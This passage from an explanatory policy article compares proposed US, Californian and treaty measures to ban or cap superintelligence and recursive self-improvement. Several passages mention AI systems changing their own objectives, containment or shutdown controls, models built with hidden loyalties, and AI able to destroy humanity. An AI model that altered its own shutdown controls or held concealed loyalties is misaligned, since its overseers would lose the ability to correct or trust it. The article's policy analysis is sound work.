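American legislators have proposed firmer limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A few days later, Representative Ro Khanna shared a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes its main provisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator, Josh Becker,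 followed on 7 December with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Focal News, 2026, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*).

| Bill | What it would ban or limit | Enforcement | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently, and systems with listed "precursor" traits, with a pause in advanced development | A Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September, not passed |
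| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until an agency approves | Licences for training and deployment, auditors inside every frontier company, criminal penalties | Announced in September, not law |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | The share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement | Independent checks on monthly safety reports, with caps adjusted every quarter | Introduced on 7 December |

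All three bills mainly target AI research, though Khanna's would also regulate the advanced chips that AI companies use. Khanna's bill would call for the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and use targeted export controls against dangerous AI projects in China and elsewhere. The criminal penalties would apply to individual employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna based the bill partly on talks with METR and MIRI.

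California's bill is the closest to Kokotajlo's 80/20 split. Adjusting the cap every quarter would let the state tighten it as companies bought more chips, so the cap needn't lose its effect within a year. The bill is part of a wider package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A state law could matter a lot because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California.

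The federal bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

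### What counts as self-improvement

A serious objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, summed up in the headline of Reason's article, is that a ban meant for future systems could cover existing ones. The narrower ban avoids arguments about what superintelligence is, but its supporters would still have to define self-improvement.

A ban on AI that improves itself would be hard to define. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, runs on Gemini and helped to speed up Gemini's training. A broad definition would make such work illegal, along with a great deal of ordinary programming at every AI company. A narrow one might cover only AI that improves itself with no human involved, and a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. A cap on computing power would also be hard to define, because someone must decide which experiments count towards it.

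MIRI's draft avoids some of this by using numbers. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which can't be tested safely. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector can count operations much more easily than judge intentions. But numerical limits go out of date as methods improve, and the research ban still needs a definition in words. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes software such as spellcheckers.

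A legislature could combine the two approaches by banning a short list of clearly described practices, setting numerical limits on the rest, and letting an agency revise both. Khanna and the Californian sponsors both propose giving an agency some of this discretion. That would make the law more adaptable but give the agency a lot of power.

### Halting data centres

A simpler proposal is to stop building data centres. Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and the idea has become a common response to public anger about AI.

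A moratorium on new data centres would be the easiest of these measures to check, since neighbours and satellites can see a large building site. It would also affect supply, because most new AI chips go to the United States. But companies would keep their existing data centres, which may be enough for a software explosion, and fabs would keep making chips that buyers could install in other countries. IFP objects that a ban would block other uses of new data centres as well as slowing AI research. A company short of chips might even cut its service to customers first to protect its research, which is the reverse of what Kokotajlo and IFP want.

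### Competitiveness, lost benefits and power

Opponents of slowing down argue that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues largely agree if the pause is one-sided. They think it might give the United States only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they propose including China. Kokotajlo responds that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. That argument is plausible while China is behind, but it gets weaker as the gap closes.

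China has some reason to accept an agreement because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, many American officials would see a tie as a loss. Friedman adds that an agreement called "trustless" would still require each side to trust inspectors, monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. Friedman also says that Plan A treats Taiwan as a side issue, although Taiwan makes most of the chips.

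The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer, because nobody knows which cures or inventions a slowdown would delay. Kokotajlo replies that even if AI stopped improving today, putting it to use would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet has. In the Plan A scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s despite the slowdown. That figure comes from the project's own model, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI will cause such growth. MIRI's halt would mean losing more of the benefits, although it would still allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

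Critics also worry about concentrated power. MIRI's agreement would put AI infrastructure under central supervision, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to compare the plan with the race instead of with an ideal world, but it doesn't show that the two governments with a veto would use their powers well. Plan A addresses the worry somewhat better, since each country would regulate its own companies and the public could see the research. That visibility would make it harder for a company to build hidden loyalties into a model that governments or armies later depend on.

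IFP would avoid creating any regulatory body that officials are likely to misuse and would focus on steps worth taking even if automated research turns out to be harmless. That is a sensible start, but a government that took only those steps would still need new powers if research suddenly accelerated.

### No proposal relies mainly on robots

None of these proposals focuses on robots. MIRI's draft would affect them only through the chips and training runs used for their software, and the American bills cover AI models and the companies that train them.

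Plan A comes closest to controlling robot manufacturing. A footnote in the plan, quoted by a reader in the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, refers to "severe limits on AI progress and robot production" negotiated by governments. Countries would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor, so that nobody could secretly build up an overwhelming industrial lead. They would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. The plan would therefore still restrain the physical economy mainly by limiting chips. If robots take a year or more to double their number at first, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, the growth limit would probably have little effect on robot production until that production began to accelerate.
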